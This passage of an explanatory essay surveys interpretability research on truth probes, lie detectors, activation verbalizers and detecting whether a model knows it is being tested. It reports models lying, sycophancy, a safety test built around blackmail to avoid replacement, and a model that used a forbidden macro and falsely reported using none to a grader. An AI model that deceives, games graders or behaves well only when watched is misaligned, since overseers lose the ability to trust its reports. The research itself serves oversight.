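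They first looked for the activations that mattered. They took a prompt that asked LLaMA-2-13B whether Chicago is in Canada and swapped in activations, one at a time, from a run in which the city was Toronto. Among those that pushed the answer towards "TRUE" was a group at the end of the statement, over its last word and the full stop. They took their direction from there, as the difference between the average activation for true statements, $\mu^+$, and the average for false ones, $\mu^-$:

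$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-$$

In the two larger models, with 13 and 70 billion parameters, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger or smaller were right about more than 95 percent of statements about what Spanish words mean. The two sets share almost no vocabulary or subject matter, so this is much better evidence than Azaria and Mitchell had. Plausibility can't fully explain the result. Negated Spanish statements are usually true when their endings are improbable (the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89), and probes trained on plausible text did worse than chance on sets like this.

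Even so, the truth direction varied across the network's layers. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements about cities differed along one direction, and the negated statements differed along the opposite one. The two directions were at right angles in later layers and aligned in still later ones. Poulis and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2026. In layers 4 to 10, their probes for simple facts ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC near 0, but in the middle layers they ranked them well. Levinstein and Herrmann had examined only the last nine layers of their model, so the choice of layers may explain part of the disagreement between these studies.

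Marks and Tegmark then added $\theta$ to the activations for false Spanish statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label them. Let $d$ be the average probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE". They measured the effect on false statements as

$$\frac{d^*_{\text{false}} - d_{\text{false}}}{d_{\text{true}} - d_{\text{false}}},$$

where the star marks the runs with the intervention. A value of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model called false statements true as confidently as it did real truths.

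| How the researchers found the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negated cities, difference of averages | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negated cities, ordinary linear probe | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negated cities, Burns's method | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Probable and improbable text, difference of averages | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

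The first three directions classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects in the smaller model differed greatly. Accuracy was again a poor guide to which direction the network uses.

The last row complicates the claim that the direction represents truth. A direction taken from non-factual text, which was a poor classifier of truth overall, also made the model call many false statements true. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this is because truth and probability have a correlation of 0.95 in the Spanish statements. But they report interventions only on these statements, so the interventions are weaker evidence than the transfer results that the direction represents truth rather than plausibility. Repeating the interventions on the negated Spanish statements would help, since a push towards *plausible* should no longer produce the answer "TRUE" there. Marks and Tegmark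 also say that they can't separate truth from what people commonly believe, because they used only uncontroversial statements.

### Lie detectors in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has mostly tried to detect lies, which requires evidence of what the model believes as well as what is true. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and gave a wrong answer about a statement that it otherwise gets right. This definition suits the purpose because the model's correct answers elsewhere show that it wasn't just ignorant.

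The main question is whether a probe trained on one kind of lie works on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested this on Llama-3.3-70B. Each probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on the kind of example it was trained on. But probes trained on sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear, failed on the study's main collection of true and false statements, and a probe trained on what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on every one. Some direction evidently works for all of these cases, but training on one kind doesn't reliably find it, and a probe that succeeds on every known kind may still fail on a new one.

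The same study found that the directions for sycophancy and the other kinds were more similar in base models, which have only learned to predict text, than in chat models. Later training seems to have caused the difference, so a developer who has validated a probe on one version of a model should test it again after further training.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked three models to play characters who deny well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 responses. A probe for truth should flag a conspiracy theorist's false claims, whereas one that follows the character's beliefs should let them through. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed. The failures were worst when the true and false answers both came from the same character, so that the probe could not succeed just by noticing that the model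 was playing a role.

In all these experiments the researchers infer what the model believes from its ordinary behaviour. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, on 31 ordinary models prompted to lie and 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradict what they say. He checked the trained models' beliefs in the reasoning they wrote out before answering. All four detectors worked better on the more capable ordinary models, but both probes did much worse on the trained models. Only a detector that read the written reasoning remained accurate there, with 82 percent accuracy averaged over lies and honest answers, and Cooney notes that it had an advantage because he had selected beliefs that were visible in that reasoning. He concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

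Probes now also need to be compared with simply asking the model whether a statement is true. Azaria and Mitchell found in 2023 that this barely worked with OPT. In 2025, Anthropic reported an average AUROC of 0.82 from asking models whether their own statements were truthful, even for lies that the models had been fine-tuned to tell. Fine-tuning a model for honesty before asking raised this to 0.88. But the lying models had not learned to defend their lies when questioned, and a probe would be most useful for models that had.

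Even a perfect probe for truth would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some openly available models can reliably mislead without saying anything false. Similarly, someone asked whether he has sent a report might reply that he was working on it all morning. A probe could correctly label this reply "true" even if it misled the person who asked.

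There is good evidence that large models carry information about the truth of simple statements that a linear probe can read, and some evidence that the models use it to label statements. There is only weak evidence that any known direction represents what a model *believes*, across subjects and while the model is lying or playing a role.

### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose a truth probe labels the false sentence "The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon" as true. The network may represent the sentence as false, and the probe may have misread the activation. The network may instead wrongly represent the sentence as true. Or the activation may accurately track something other than truth, such as what people commonly say. The *attribution problem* is to determine which of these explanations is correct.

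Higher accuracy wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose a network is wrong about ten statements out of a hundred. A probe that read its beliefs perfectly would score 90 percent, the same score as the unit for common assertion in the earlier example. A probe that scored 100 percent would be reading something other than the network's beliefs.

To find out whether the probe is at fault, a researcher can train several more on different statements and with different methods. If the error comes from one probe, most of the others should not share it. Such an error can arise, according to Marks and Tegmark, when the direction for truth overlaps with another feature's direction. An ordinary linear probe will then tilt away from truth to reduce the interference, and it may mislabel statements in which the two features combine differently than in its training data.

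She should also ask the network about the Wall in several ways, including questions whose answers depend on whether it is visible, such as whether an astronaut on the Moon could photograph it. A network that believes the Wall is visible should say yes. If the network consistently answers as though the Wall were invisible, it probably doesn't believe the Wall is visible, unless it has some reason to lie.

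It is harder to tell a mistaken network from one whose state tracks what people say. A researcher could add to the prompt reports from astronauts who looked for the Great Wall of China and couldn't see it, and a survey in which most people still said it was visible from space. A state that represents truth should then fall, while one that represents common assertion should stay high. The researcher could also lower the state directly and ask the network both whether the Wall is visible and whether most people say it is.

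| Observation | The probe is wrong | The network is mistaken | The state tracks what people say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the Wall is visible, in several ways | "no" | "yes" | either |
| Add the astronauts' reports and the survey | no clear prediction | the state falls | the state stays high |
| Lower the state and ask whether the Wall is visible | "no", as before | changes from "yes" to "no" | may or may not change |
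| Lower the state and ask whether most people say so | "yes", as before | "yes", as before | changes from "yes" to "no" |

Instead of truth, the state might track what is commonly asserted or what a character in the text believes. To check for the second possibility, von Klinski and colleagues tested their probes on characters who deny the facts.

Suppose a woman believes everything in her newspaper. Her beliefs track what the paper prints far better than they track the facts, but they are still beliefs about the world, and they are false when the paper is wrong. A network could be credulous in the same way. Under a theory such as asymmetric dependence, which considers only what a state responds to, the network's state would represent common assertion. But if the network plans, predicts and answers questions as though commonly asserted things were true, it is more natural to say that it has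 false beliefs. The woman would show that her belief was about the world by dropping it once she had good evidence that the paper was wrong. For this reason, the astronauts' reports are a better test than another thousand labeled statements.

### Four standards for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), Herrmann and Levinstein, the philosophers who tested the negated statements, propose four requirements that a state should meet to count as belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree. They look inside the network partly because the usual ways of measuring belief don't carry over to language models. An economist can get people to reveal how confident they are by paying them for accurate forecasts, but a language model can't receive the money and might not care about it.

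*Accuracy* requires that the labels a probe reads from the state be mostly right on statements where the model ought to know the answer. If a model's beliefs were no better than chance, they would not help explain why it does so well. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this with interpreting someone who speaks an unfamiliar language. One starts by assuming that she is right about whether it is raining, not about monetary policy. They considered requiring only that the beliefs be *reasonable*, given the training text, but decided this would be much harder to test. Azaria and Mitchell's probes meet the accuracy requirement weakly, and Marks and Tegmark's meet it well for simple statements.

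*Coherence* requires that a statement and its negation get opposite labels, and that two ways of saying the same thing get the same label. For example, "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same label. The method should also work on combinations, such as two statements joined by "and". Azaria and Mitchell's probes fail because of negation. Burns's method builds one part of coherence into its loss, but Herrmann and Levinstein report that it too gave unstable results when they reworded statements with negations. A method can also easily satisfy coherence by accident, since what most Westerners believe is about as coherent as the truth.

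*Uniformity* requires that the same method of reading the state work across subjects. If "true" lies in one direction for cities and in the opposite direction for numbers, the representation isn't uniform, even if separate probes trained on each subject are perfectly accurate. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this requirement is partly for researchers' convenience. A network could keep track of truth piecemeal, but then there would be no single state for a researcher to read. A better theory of where to look might also reveal a uniformity that simple probes miss.

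An auditor depends most on uniformity. She can check a probe's accuracy only on settled questions, but she wants to know what the model believes about unsettled ones, or about its own situation. A probe's accuracy on capital cities doesn't help her if the probe fails on those questions. The transfer from numbers to Spanish words is evidence for uniformity, but the results on sycophancy, role-play and hidden beliefs are evidence against it.

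*Use* requires the state to help determine the output as a belief would. Suppose a model has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day, and picks the umbrella. If a researcher pushes its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards *false*, it should pick something else, perhaps the newspaper. Marks and Tegmark's interventions are evidence of use, but only when a model is labelling statements "TRUE" or "FALSE". Other effects are harder to predict than they are for grammar, because they depend on what the model is trying to do. For example, true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one, but the two would say very different things.

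Herrmann and Levinstein leave Harding's misrepresentation criterion off their list because they consider it redundant, since any state that represents truth could assign a statement the wrong truth value. That is correct, but it assumes that the state represents truth, which the attribution problem calls into question. A state that represents whether a statement is commonly asserted could also score highly on accuracy, coherence and uniformity, at least for single statements on settled subjects. Of the four requirements, use is the most likely to exclude such a state, and researchers have tested use the least.

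### Concepts, propositions and attitudes

A network can have the concept of truth without believing any particular thing. Chalmers distinguishes *conceptual* interpretability, the study of which concepts are active in a system, from *propositional* interpretability, the study of which attitudes it has to which propositions. A system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even when the proposition is known, the system may hold it as a goal or a supposition rather than a belief.

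A truth probe applies to a whole statement rather than a single concept, but the researcher supplies the statement and the probe adds only a label. That label could correspond to a judgement that the statement is true, to a supposition, or to the view of whoever is speaking in the text. To rule out supposition, the researcher could begin a prompt with "Suppose that Hanoi is in Poland" and probe the model's internal state at the end of the sentence. If the probe labels the sentence "true", the state doesn't distinguish what the model accepts from what it is only supposing. The researcher could also withdraw the supposition and check whether the model still relies on it. If an intervention makes a model more likely to say "TRUE", it may only be promoting the word. A change in which countries the model suggests for a trip to Hanoi would be better evidence of a belief.

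Chalmers also separates *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at a given moment, from *dispositional* ones, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France. He suggests that a network's activations encode occurrent attitudes and its weights encode dispositional ones. A probe reads activations, so it can detect at most a judgment that is active while the model processes the statement. Adding "This is a test" to the prompt can't show an auditor whether the model had already judged that it was in a test, because the sentence itself may cause that judgment.

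Chalmers's long-term goal is *thought logging*, which means keeping a running list of a system's attitudes. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and a judgement, held with a confidence of 0.8, that moving the queen will win. Probes are a poor tool for this because someone has to think of each proposition in advance. He describes a partial remedy by Feng and colleagues (2024), who trained one probe to find names in an activation, another to find countries, and a third to determine which name goes with which country. Together, the probes can produce propositions that nobody wrote in advance, such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only about the kinds of names and countries they have learned.

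## Reading activations into words

Unlike a probe, a verbalizer writes its own sentences about an activation, so it might describe something no researcher had considered, such as a plan or a suspicion. That would help an auditor who doesn't know what a model might be hiding. But a verbalizer is itself a language model, and it can write a plausible description whether or not the activation supports it.

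### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers they call activation oracles with LatentQA's question-and-answer method, but on a much wider range of questions. The training set had about a million examples. Some questions were about a chatbot's instructions ("What is the assistant's tone?"), and others were yes-or-no questions about a text ("Is this sentiment positive?"). The oracles also had to generate up to 20 tokens that came just before or after the passage that produced the activations.

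The oracle receives an activation $v$ through a placeholder in its prompt. The researchers rescale $v$ to the length of the oracle's own activation $h$ at that position, then add the two:

$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

If $h = (3, 4)$, which has length 5, and $v = (0, 2)$, the result is $(3, 9)$. The oracle therefore receives the direction of $v$ but not its length.

A harder test is whether an oracle can report something that is not in the text. For a game called Taboo, 20 copies of a model each learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracle on activations from conversations that did not reveal the word. The oracle had not been trained on activations from secret-keeping models, but it named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier interpretability method.

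### Whose knowledge is it?

A verbalizer can correctly answer a question about an activation without getting the answer from that activation. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* They call information *privileged* if you can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

Earlier studies had tested verbalizers with questions such as which currency a country uses. Li and colleagues gave the same questions to a model that received the original text but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, this model and a verbalizer trained on LatentQA both averaged 64 percent. With Ministral 8B, the text-only model averaged 68 percent and the verbalizer 61 percent. A verbalizer might recover the word "Japan" from an activation and supply "yen" from its own knowledge. When the researchers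 rebuilt the text from the activations and had a model answer from the rebuilt text, the model got 82 percent of the currencies right, compared with 79 percent for the verbalizer.

To separate the two models' knowledge, the researchers trained the target model, the one under study, on fictional biographies that the verbalizer had never seen. When the facts fitted the stereotypes that people's names suggest, the verbalizer named the right country 72 percent of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people, it was right 3 percent of the time, and its answers fitted the stereotypes better than they fitted what the target model had learned. With invented names and facts, it got nothing right.

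They also tested the reverse case, using biographies that only the verbalizer had learned. A faithful verbalizer should then have had nothing to report. It scored an average of 27 percent across six kinds of question, compared with 24 percent when both models had learned the biographies. Each question had at most ten possible answers, so lucky guesses explain part of both scores, but whether the target model had learned the biographies made no visible difference.

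These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters and earlier verbalizers than the activation oracles. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with shuffled facts on their own version of the data. Their oracles for openly available models scored about 14 percent, against 5 percent for an untrained model, and their oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35 percent. Since the oracles had never learned the biographies and the prompt contained only a name, they must have got some of this information from the activations. Better training can evidently produce a verbalizer that conveys privileged information, though even the Haiku 3.5 oracle gave mostly wrong answers.

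### How confident is an oracle?

An oracle that is often wrong could still be useful if it indicated which answers to trust. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tested this with the Taboo game, using four oracles and 6,000 trials for each method. Without the activations, an oracle's input would be the same for all 20 secret words, so it could be right at most 5 percent of the time. The oracles' ordinary written answers were right 22 to 43 percent of the time, which is clear evidence that the activations carried information about the word.

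The oracles' own confidence ratings were almost useless. One oracle output "100" nearly every time. Another gave 100 percent both when it correctly named the secret word "blue" and when it answered wrongly. Asking the same question twenty times and counting how often the answers agreed worked much better, giving 75 percent for the right answer and 10 percent for the wrong one.

The best method was to compute the probability the oracle assigned to each of the 20 candidate words. Accuracy rose to between 53 and 65 percent, and the resulting confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.92. In free text, the oracles had often written something generic, such as "secret" or "password", even when their probabilities favoured the right word. Torrielli and colleagues also cite Jakkli and colleagues, who found that about half of one oracle's free-text answers on safety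 tasks were too generic to check.

The main advantage of a verbalizer over a probe is that an auditor can use it without a list of candidates, as when she is looking for an unknown objective. She loses that advantage if she only wants to know whether a model is treating its task as a test, because she already knows what to look for.

### Natural language autoencoders

The natural language autoencoder that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built doesn't need a question, because its verbalizer learns by helping its reconstructor to rebuild the activation $h$ from a text. The researchers measure how close the rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ comes by the *fraction of variance explained*:

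$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. A reconstructor that produced $\bar{h}$ for every text would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if the average squared distance from $\bar{h}$ is 0.5 and the average squared error of the reconstructions is 0.15, the score is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached scores between 0.6 and 0.8.

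Training reduces the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat{h}$, whether or not the description is true. The text affects the loss only through $\hat{h}$, the list of numbers that the reconstructor computes from it. If a false sentence about a Korean king brings $\hat{h}$ closer to $h$, training rewards the sentence. The text doesn't have to be readable either. In some early runs, the verbalizer's text became garbled while the fraction of variance explained kept rising.

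The descriptions are readable because of how training starts. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote summaries of many passages, both models learned from these, and a penalty then kept the verbalizer from drifting too far from that style. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prompted Claude to say what a language model reading the passage must be "thinking about", and they acknowledge that this "deliberately leads the witness". A description that sounds like a report of someone's thoughts may therefore get its tone from these summaries, regardless of what the activation contains.

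### Editing a description

One can test part of a description by changing it and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes to match. In one experiment, the first line of a couplet ended with "grab it", and Claude Opus 4.6 normally rhymed this with "rabbit". The verbalizer's description of the activation at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference $\Delta$ between the two results:

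$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When $\alpha$ was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". This worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about "a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with one rebuilt from the edited description didn't change the rhyme. It did in an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier work had found signs of planning.

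The result is good evidence that the model was using something about a rabbit before it wrote the line, but it doesn't support the rest of the description. The description also mentioned a header reading "Foolish poetry!", which was not in the prompt. Both versions of the description mentioned this header, so its effect would largely cancel when the researchers took the difference. An edit like this can therefore succeed no matter how many false statements surround the edited words.

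Steering towards "mouse" might also just make the model more likely to say "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6's instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers, and when a user asked for an odd number, it almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random direction. The edit didn't name a number, so its effect seems to have come from what the description said about the reward. But the setup was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour in the public version of the model.

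Some descriptions led the researchers to discoveries they could check independently. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian long before the answer began. The researchers suspected a fault in the training data, and later found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not.

Another success is harder to interpret. Researchers had trained a model on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, and the verbalizer's descriptions sometimes mentioned this study. But the verbalizer started as a copy of that model, so the information could have come from its own weights. A verbalizer for a later layer did not mention reward models, which suggests that the activations had some effect on the descriptions. The source may not matter to an auditor, who learns something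 about the model either way, but she can't conclude that the activation represented the study.

### How much of a description is true?

Claims about the source text are the easiest to check. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details, and that claims were more reliable if they recurred at several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. But deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated false claim, so the related ones had evidently been helping the reconstructor.

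*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured both the accuracy and the usefulness of descriptions from four released autoencoders. One language model compared every claim in a description with the source text. Another saw only the description and had to answer questions about the text, such as its topic or tense, and pick the real continuation from ten candidates.

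| Autoencoder for | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Classification questions answered correctly | Continuations identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 79.4% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 84.7% | 96.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 85.7% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 82.7% | 99.0% |

A description can be useful even if most of its claims are false. One source text said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the man's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave his real name as "Kristopher Ellis" and then as something else. A reader would get the name wrong but correctly conclude that the text was about somebody's real name.

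The percentages in the second column measure agreement with the text, but a claim the text doesn't support can still be true of the activation. If a model plans to end a line with "rabbit" and the word has not appeared yet, a correct report of the plan counts as unsupported. This doesn't explain the invented names, but it means the share of false claims about the activations could be lower than the table suggests.

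Lek and colleagues also trained autoencoders for three open models and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The correlations Lek and colleagues report, between 0.78 and 0.96, are of limited use because they relate the fraction of variance explained to an index that combines unsupported claims with writing defects. Also, two quantities that both rise during training will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

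The loss can also fail to reward a true statement. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ or $(0,-1)$, and the reconstruction must also have length 1. The lowest average loss for a given description is

$$2 - 2\lVert \mu \rVert,$$

where $\mu$ is the average of the activations that the description leaves open. Without any description, $\mu$ is zero and the loss is 2. A description that correctly says the activation is horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but the two that remain also average to zero, so the loss is still 2. Training has no reason to favour this description over silence.

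Lek and colleagues therefore replaced the reconstructor with a model that uses the description to remove noise from a blurred activation. Knowing that the activation is horizontal does help with this task. They report that the change kept the descriptions useful while limiting the growth of confabulation. They acknowledge that the new training may still reward unsupported wording, because it doesn't compare the description with the text either.

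### Identifying an activation and describing it

A guest at a party can identify someone with a false description, such as "the man with the whisky" when his glass contains apple juice. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, argues that training only requires a text to identify its activation, not to describe it truthfully. The activation must be recoverable from the text, but training never compares a good text with a false one about the same activation.

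He tested this on a released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B by running candidate descriptions through the reconstructor and measuring how closely each result matched the activation. Across 40 conversations, the verbalizer's own description beat eight descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. He then compared it with versions that changed one claim, such as replacing "trademark" with "copyright". The original description won only 60.2 percent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, this is compatible with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

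The experiment gives no sign that the verbalizer and the reconstructor developed a private code that only looks like English. Rewording a description without changing its meaning harmed reconstruction only about 2 percent as much as substituting a description of another conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French had little effect on reconstruction.

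Denamganaï's comparison with rivals is weakened by its assumption that the verbalizer's own description is true. More than 90 percent of the claims from the Qwen2.5-7B autoencoder that Lek and colleagues tested had no support in the text. Replacing one false claim with another shouldn't lower the score, so false original claims would push the result towards 50 percent. A better test would start with claims that someone had checked. Even so, the perfect score on identification shows that a description can lead back to the right activation without being accurate in detail, so a high fraction of variance explained is poor evidence that any particular sentence in the description is true.

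### Words a model is ready to say

One can also turn activations into words without a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, measure how a small change in an activation affects what the model says, now or later in the text. They average this effect over positions and over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

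Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last layer's activation at the same or a later position $t'$. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual final step gives a score for every word in its vocabulary. The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens and read off the highest-scoring words.

The averaging separates a general tendency to output a word from effects that depend on context. Suppose that raising one number in the activation by 1 always raises the score of "red" by 2, but raises the score of "ripe" by 3 in texts about raspberries and lowers it by 3 in texts about blackberries. If the two kinds of text are equally common, the average effect is 2 for "red" and 0 for "ripe", so the lens labels this number "red".

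The lens can't invent details such as a Korean chronicle, because it only does a multiplication and ranks words by the result. But it gives single words instead of sentences. Most of its output is unreadable in the first third of the layers, and in the last few layers it mainly shows the word the model is about to write. In the layers between, it often shows words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done".

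A direction labelled "France" tends, by construction, to make the model say "France", so that effect alone is not evidence that the direction represents the country. The direction's other effects are better evidence. Anthropic reports that once "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. The researchers intervene by measuring how strongly an activation points along the directions for two words, then swapping the two values and leaving the rest alone. If the model then gives the capital and the currency of another country, it is using the activation as information about a country. When the researchers stopped Claude from using any of these directions, it still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

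Gurnee and colleagues also predicted that if a model reasons using internal states that correspond to things it might say, then training it to say different things when interrupted should also change its behaviour when it isn't interrupted. They trained a model to state ethical principles when asked to stop and reflect, and its behaviour improved in conversations without any such request. After this training, the lens showed words like "honest" and "integrity", and removing the directions for those words undid most of the improvement.

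These results support the claim that some states carry information in a format later layers can use, and that the model does use it. They don't yet show that a state represents a whole proposition. If the lens shows "fake" and "email", the model might be representing the email as fake, or representing a real email about a fake passport.

Gurnee and colleagues compare these states to the *global workspace* of a theory in neuroscience, in which the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. Anthropic invited outside experts to respond in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory. They explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the study was still changing while they wrote, partly in response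 to their questions, so their commentary is less independent than an ordinary reply. They discuss whether Claude is conscious, while Gurnee and colleagues take a position only on the function of consciousness, not on experience. Gurnee and colleagues also acknowledge that a language model lacks the loops through which a brain's workspace sends information back. The interventions would still be evidence that the model uses these states even if the comparison with the brain turned out to be poor.

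### Reports of evaluation awareness

One of Anthropic's safety tests checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is going to have it replaced and that he is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but a description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

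To look for such cases systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions at 50 random tokens of each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any of them mentioned an evaluation. They had no independent measure of what the model believed, so they checked whether the number of such transcripts changed when the model's belief about being tested should have changed.

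- They compared tests with ordinary use. More than 5 percent of transcripts counted as aware on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model itself never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts of employees using Claude for programming, two counted as aware.
- They steered the model with a direction taken from a prompt that said it was undergoing testing. Adding the direction raised the count on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the count.
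- They made tests more realistic. For example, they rewrote a multiple-choice chemistry problem as a message from someone who had just run the experiment. The count fell or stayed the same on all eleven evaluations, though several of the differences were within the noise.

All three results are in the predicted direction, but the size of the count means little. If one description in a thousand mentioned an evaluation by mistake, about 5 percent of transcripts would count as aware, because $1 - 0.999^{50} \approx 0.05$. With one mistake in a hundred, the figure would be 39 percent. The researchers advise using the count only for comparisons.

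The steering result is also weaker than it seems. The researchers added the direction at every layer, including the one the verbalizer reads, so the verbalizer may have detected the added direction. That would show that the verbalizer is sensitive to the direction, but not that the model had reached any conclusion.

### Did the model believe it was being tested?

The activations of Opus 4.6 meet the information criterion, because something in them differs between tests and ordinary use. This is a modest result, since a model's activations almost certainly contain enough information to identify its whole prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that their method can detect evaluation awareness that a model doesn't put into words. Whether that is right depends on the other criteria.

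It is less clear that the information was in a usable format. A verbalizer is as powerful as the model it describes, so it could find signs of a chemistry exam in an activation and itself infer that this was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues speculate that this is less likely than if they had asked the model directly, because the verbalizer receives one activation and not the whole conversation. The Jacobian lens provides better evidence because it has little capacity to draw inferences, and it sometimes showed "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests. Researchers could also borrow a control from the work on privileged information and have another copy of the model classify the transcripts from the text alone. If that copy separated tests from ordinary use equally well, the verbalizer's success would not be evidence of anything beyond the text.

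The content of the representation is also uncertain. Both programming transcripts counted as showing awareness were conversations about designing evaluations. The verbalizer may have picked up a state that means *this text is about an evaluation*, which is active in many tests, rather than *I am being evaluated*. Testing more conversations in which real users discuss evaluations would help distinguish the two.

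Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence for the use criterion. They report that removing the directions for words like "fake" and "fictional" can bring out malicious behaviour that a model hadn't otherwise shown, as one would expect if the model had been behaving well partly because it recognised a test. But the same intervention might make a model take any story more seriously, including one it had never connected with a test of itself. The lens and the verbalizer may also read different states, so success with one doesn't confirm the other.

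The misrepresentation criterion is not yet met, though the realistic tests offer good cases for checking it. A model that takes such a test for ordinary use has made a natural mistake, and a researcher could correct the model's internal state and check whether it then behaves as it does in an obvious test. Counting how often the descriptions mention evaluations can't show this, because the count doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

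To apply a theory of function, we would also need to know whether training rewarded the model for telling tests from ordinary use. A training transcript from another model, Claude Mythos Preview, suggests how this could happen. The model used a macro that its instructions had forbidden and added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The verbalizer's descriptions referred to misleading a grader. If tricks like this earned higher rewards, training could have selected a state that tracks whether someone is grading the work. That content is narrower than *this is a safety test*, and one transcript doesn't show what training rewarded.

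If the state is a belief, it should also affect the model's other conclusions, such as that Kyle does not exist, and the model should revise those conclusions when it receives good evidence against them. The experiment with "reward" and "penalty" tests one such effect, but for a different content. Without similar tests for evaluation awareness, the words "constructed scenario" could equally reflect a supposition, a comment on the style of the text, or the verbalizer's own guess.

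The experiments support the claim that Opus 4.6 carried information about being tested, and they make it plausible that models sometimes use such information, but they don't establish that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested. An auditor should be even more careful about concluding from the descriptions that a model is unaware of being tested. In the blackmail test, the model's own writing mentioned being tested more often than the descriptions did, and even descriptions taken right next to those remarks contained no sign of awareness.
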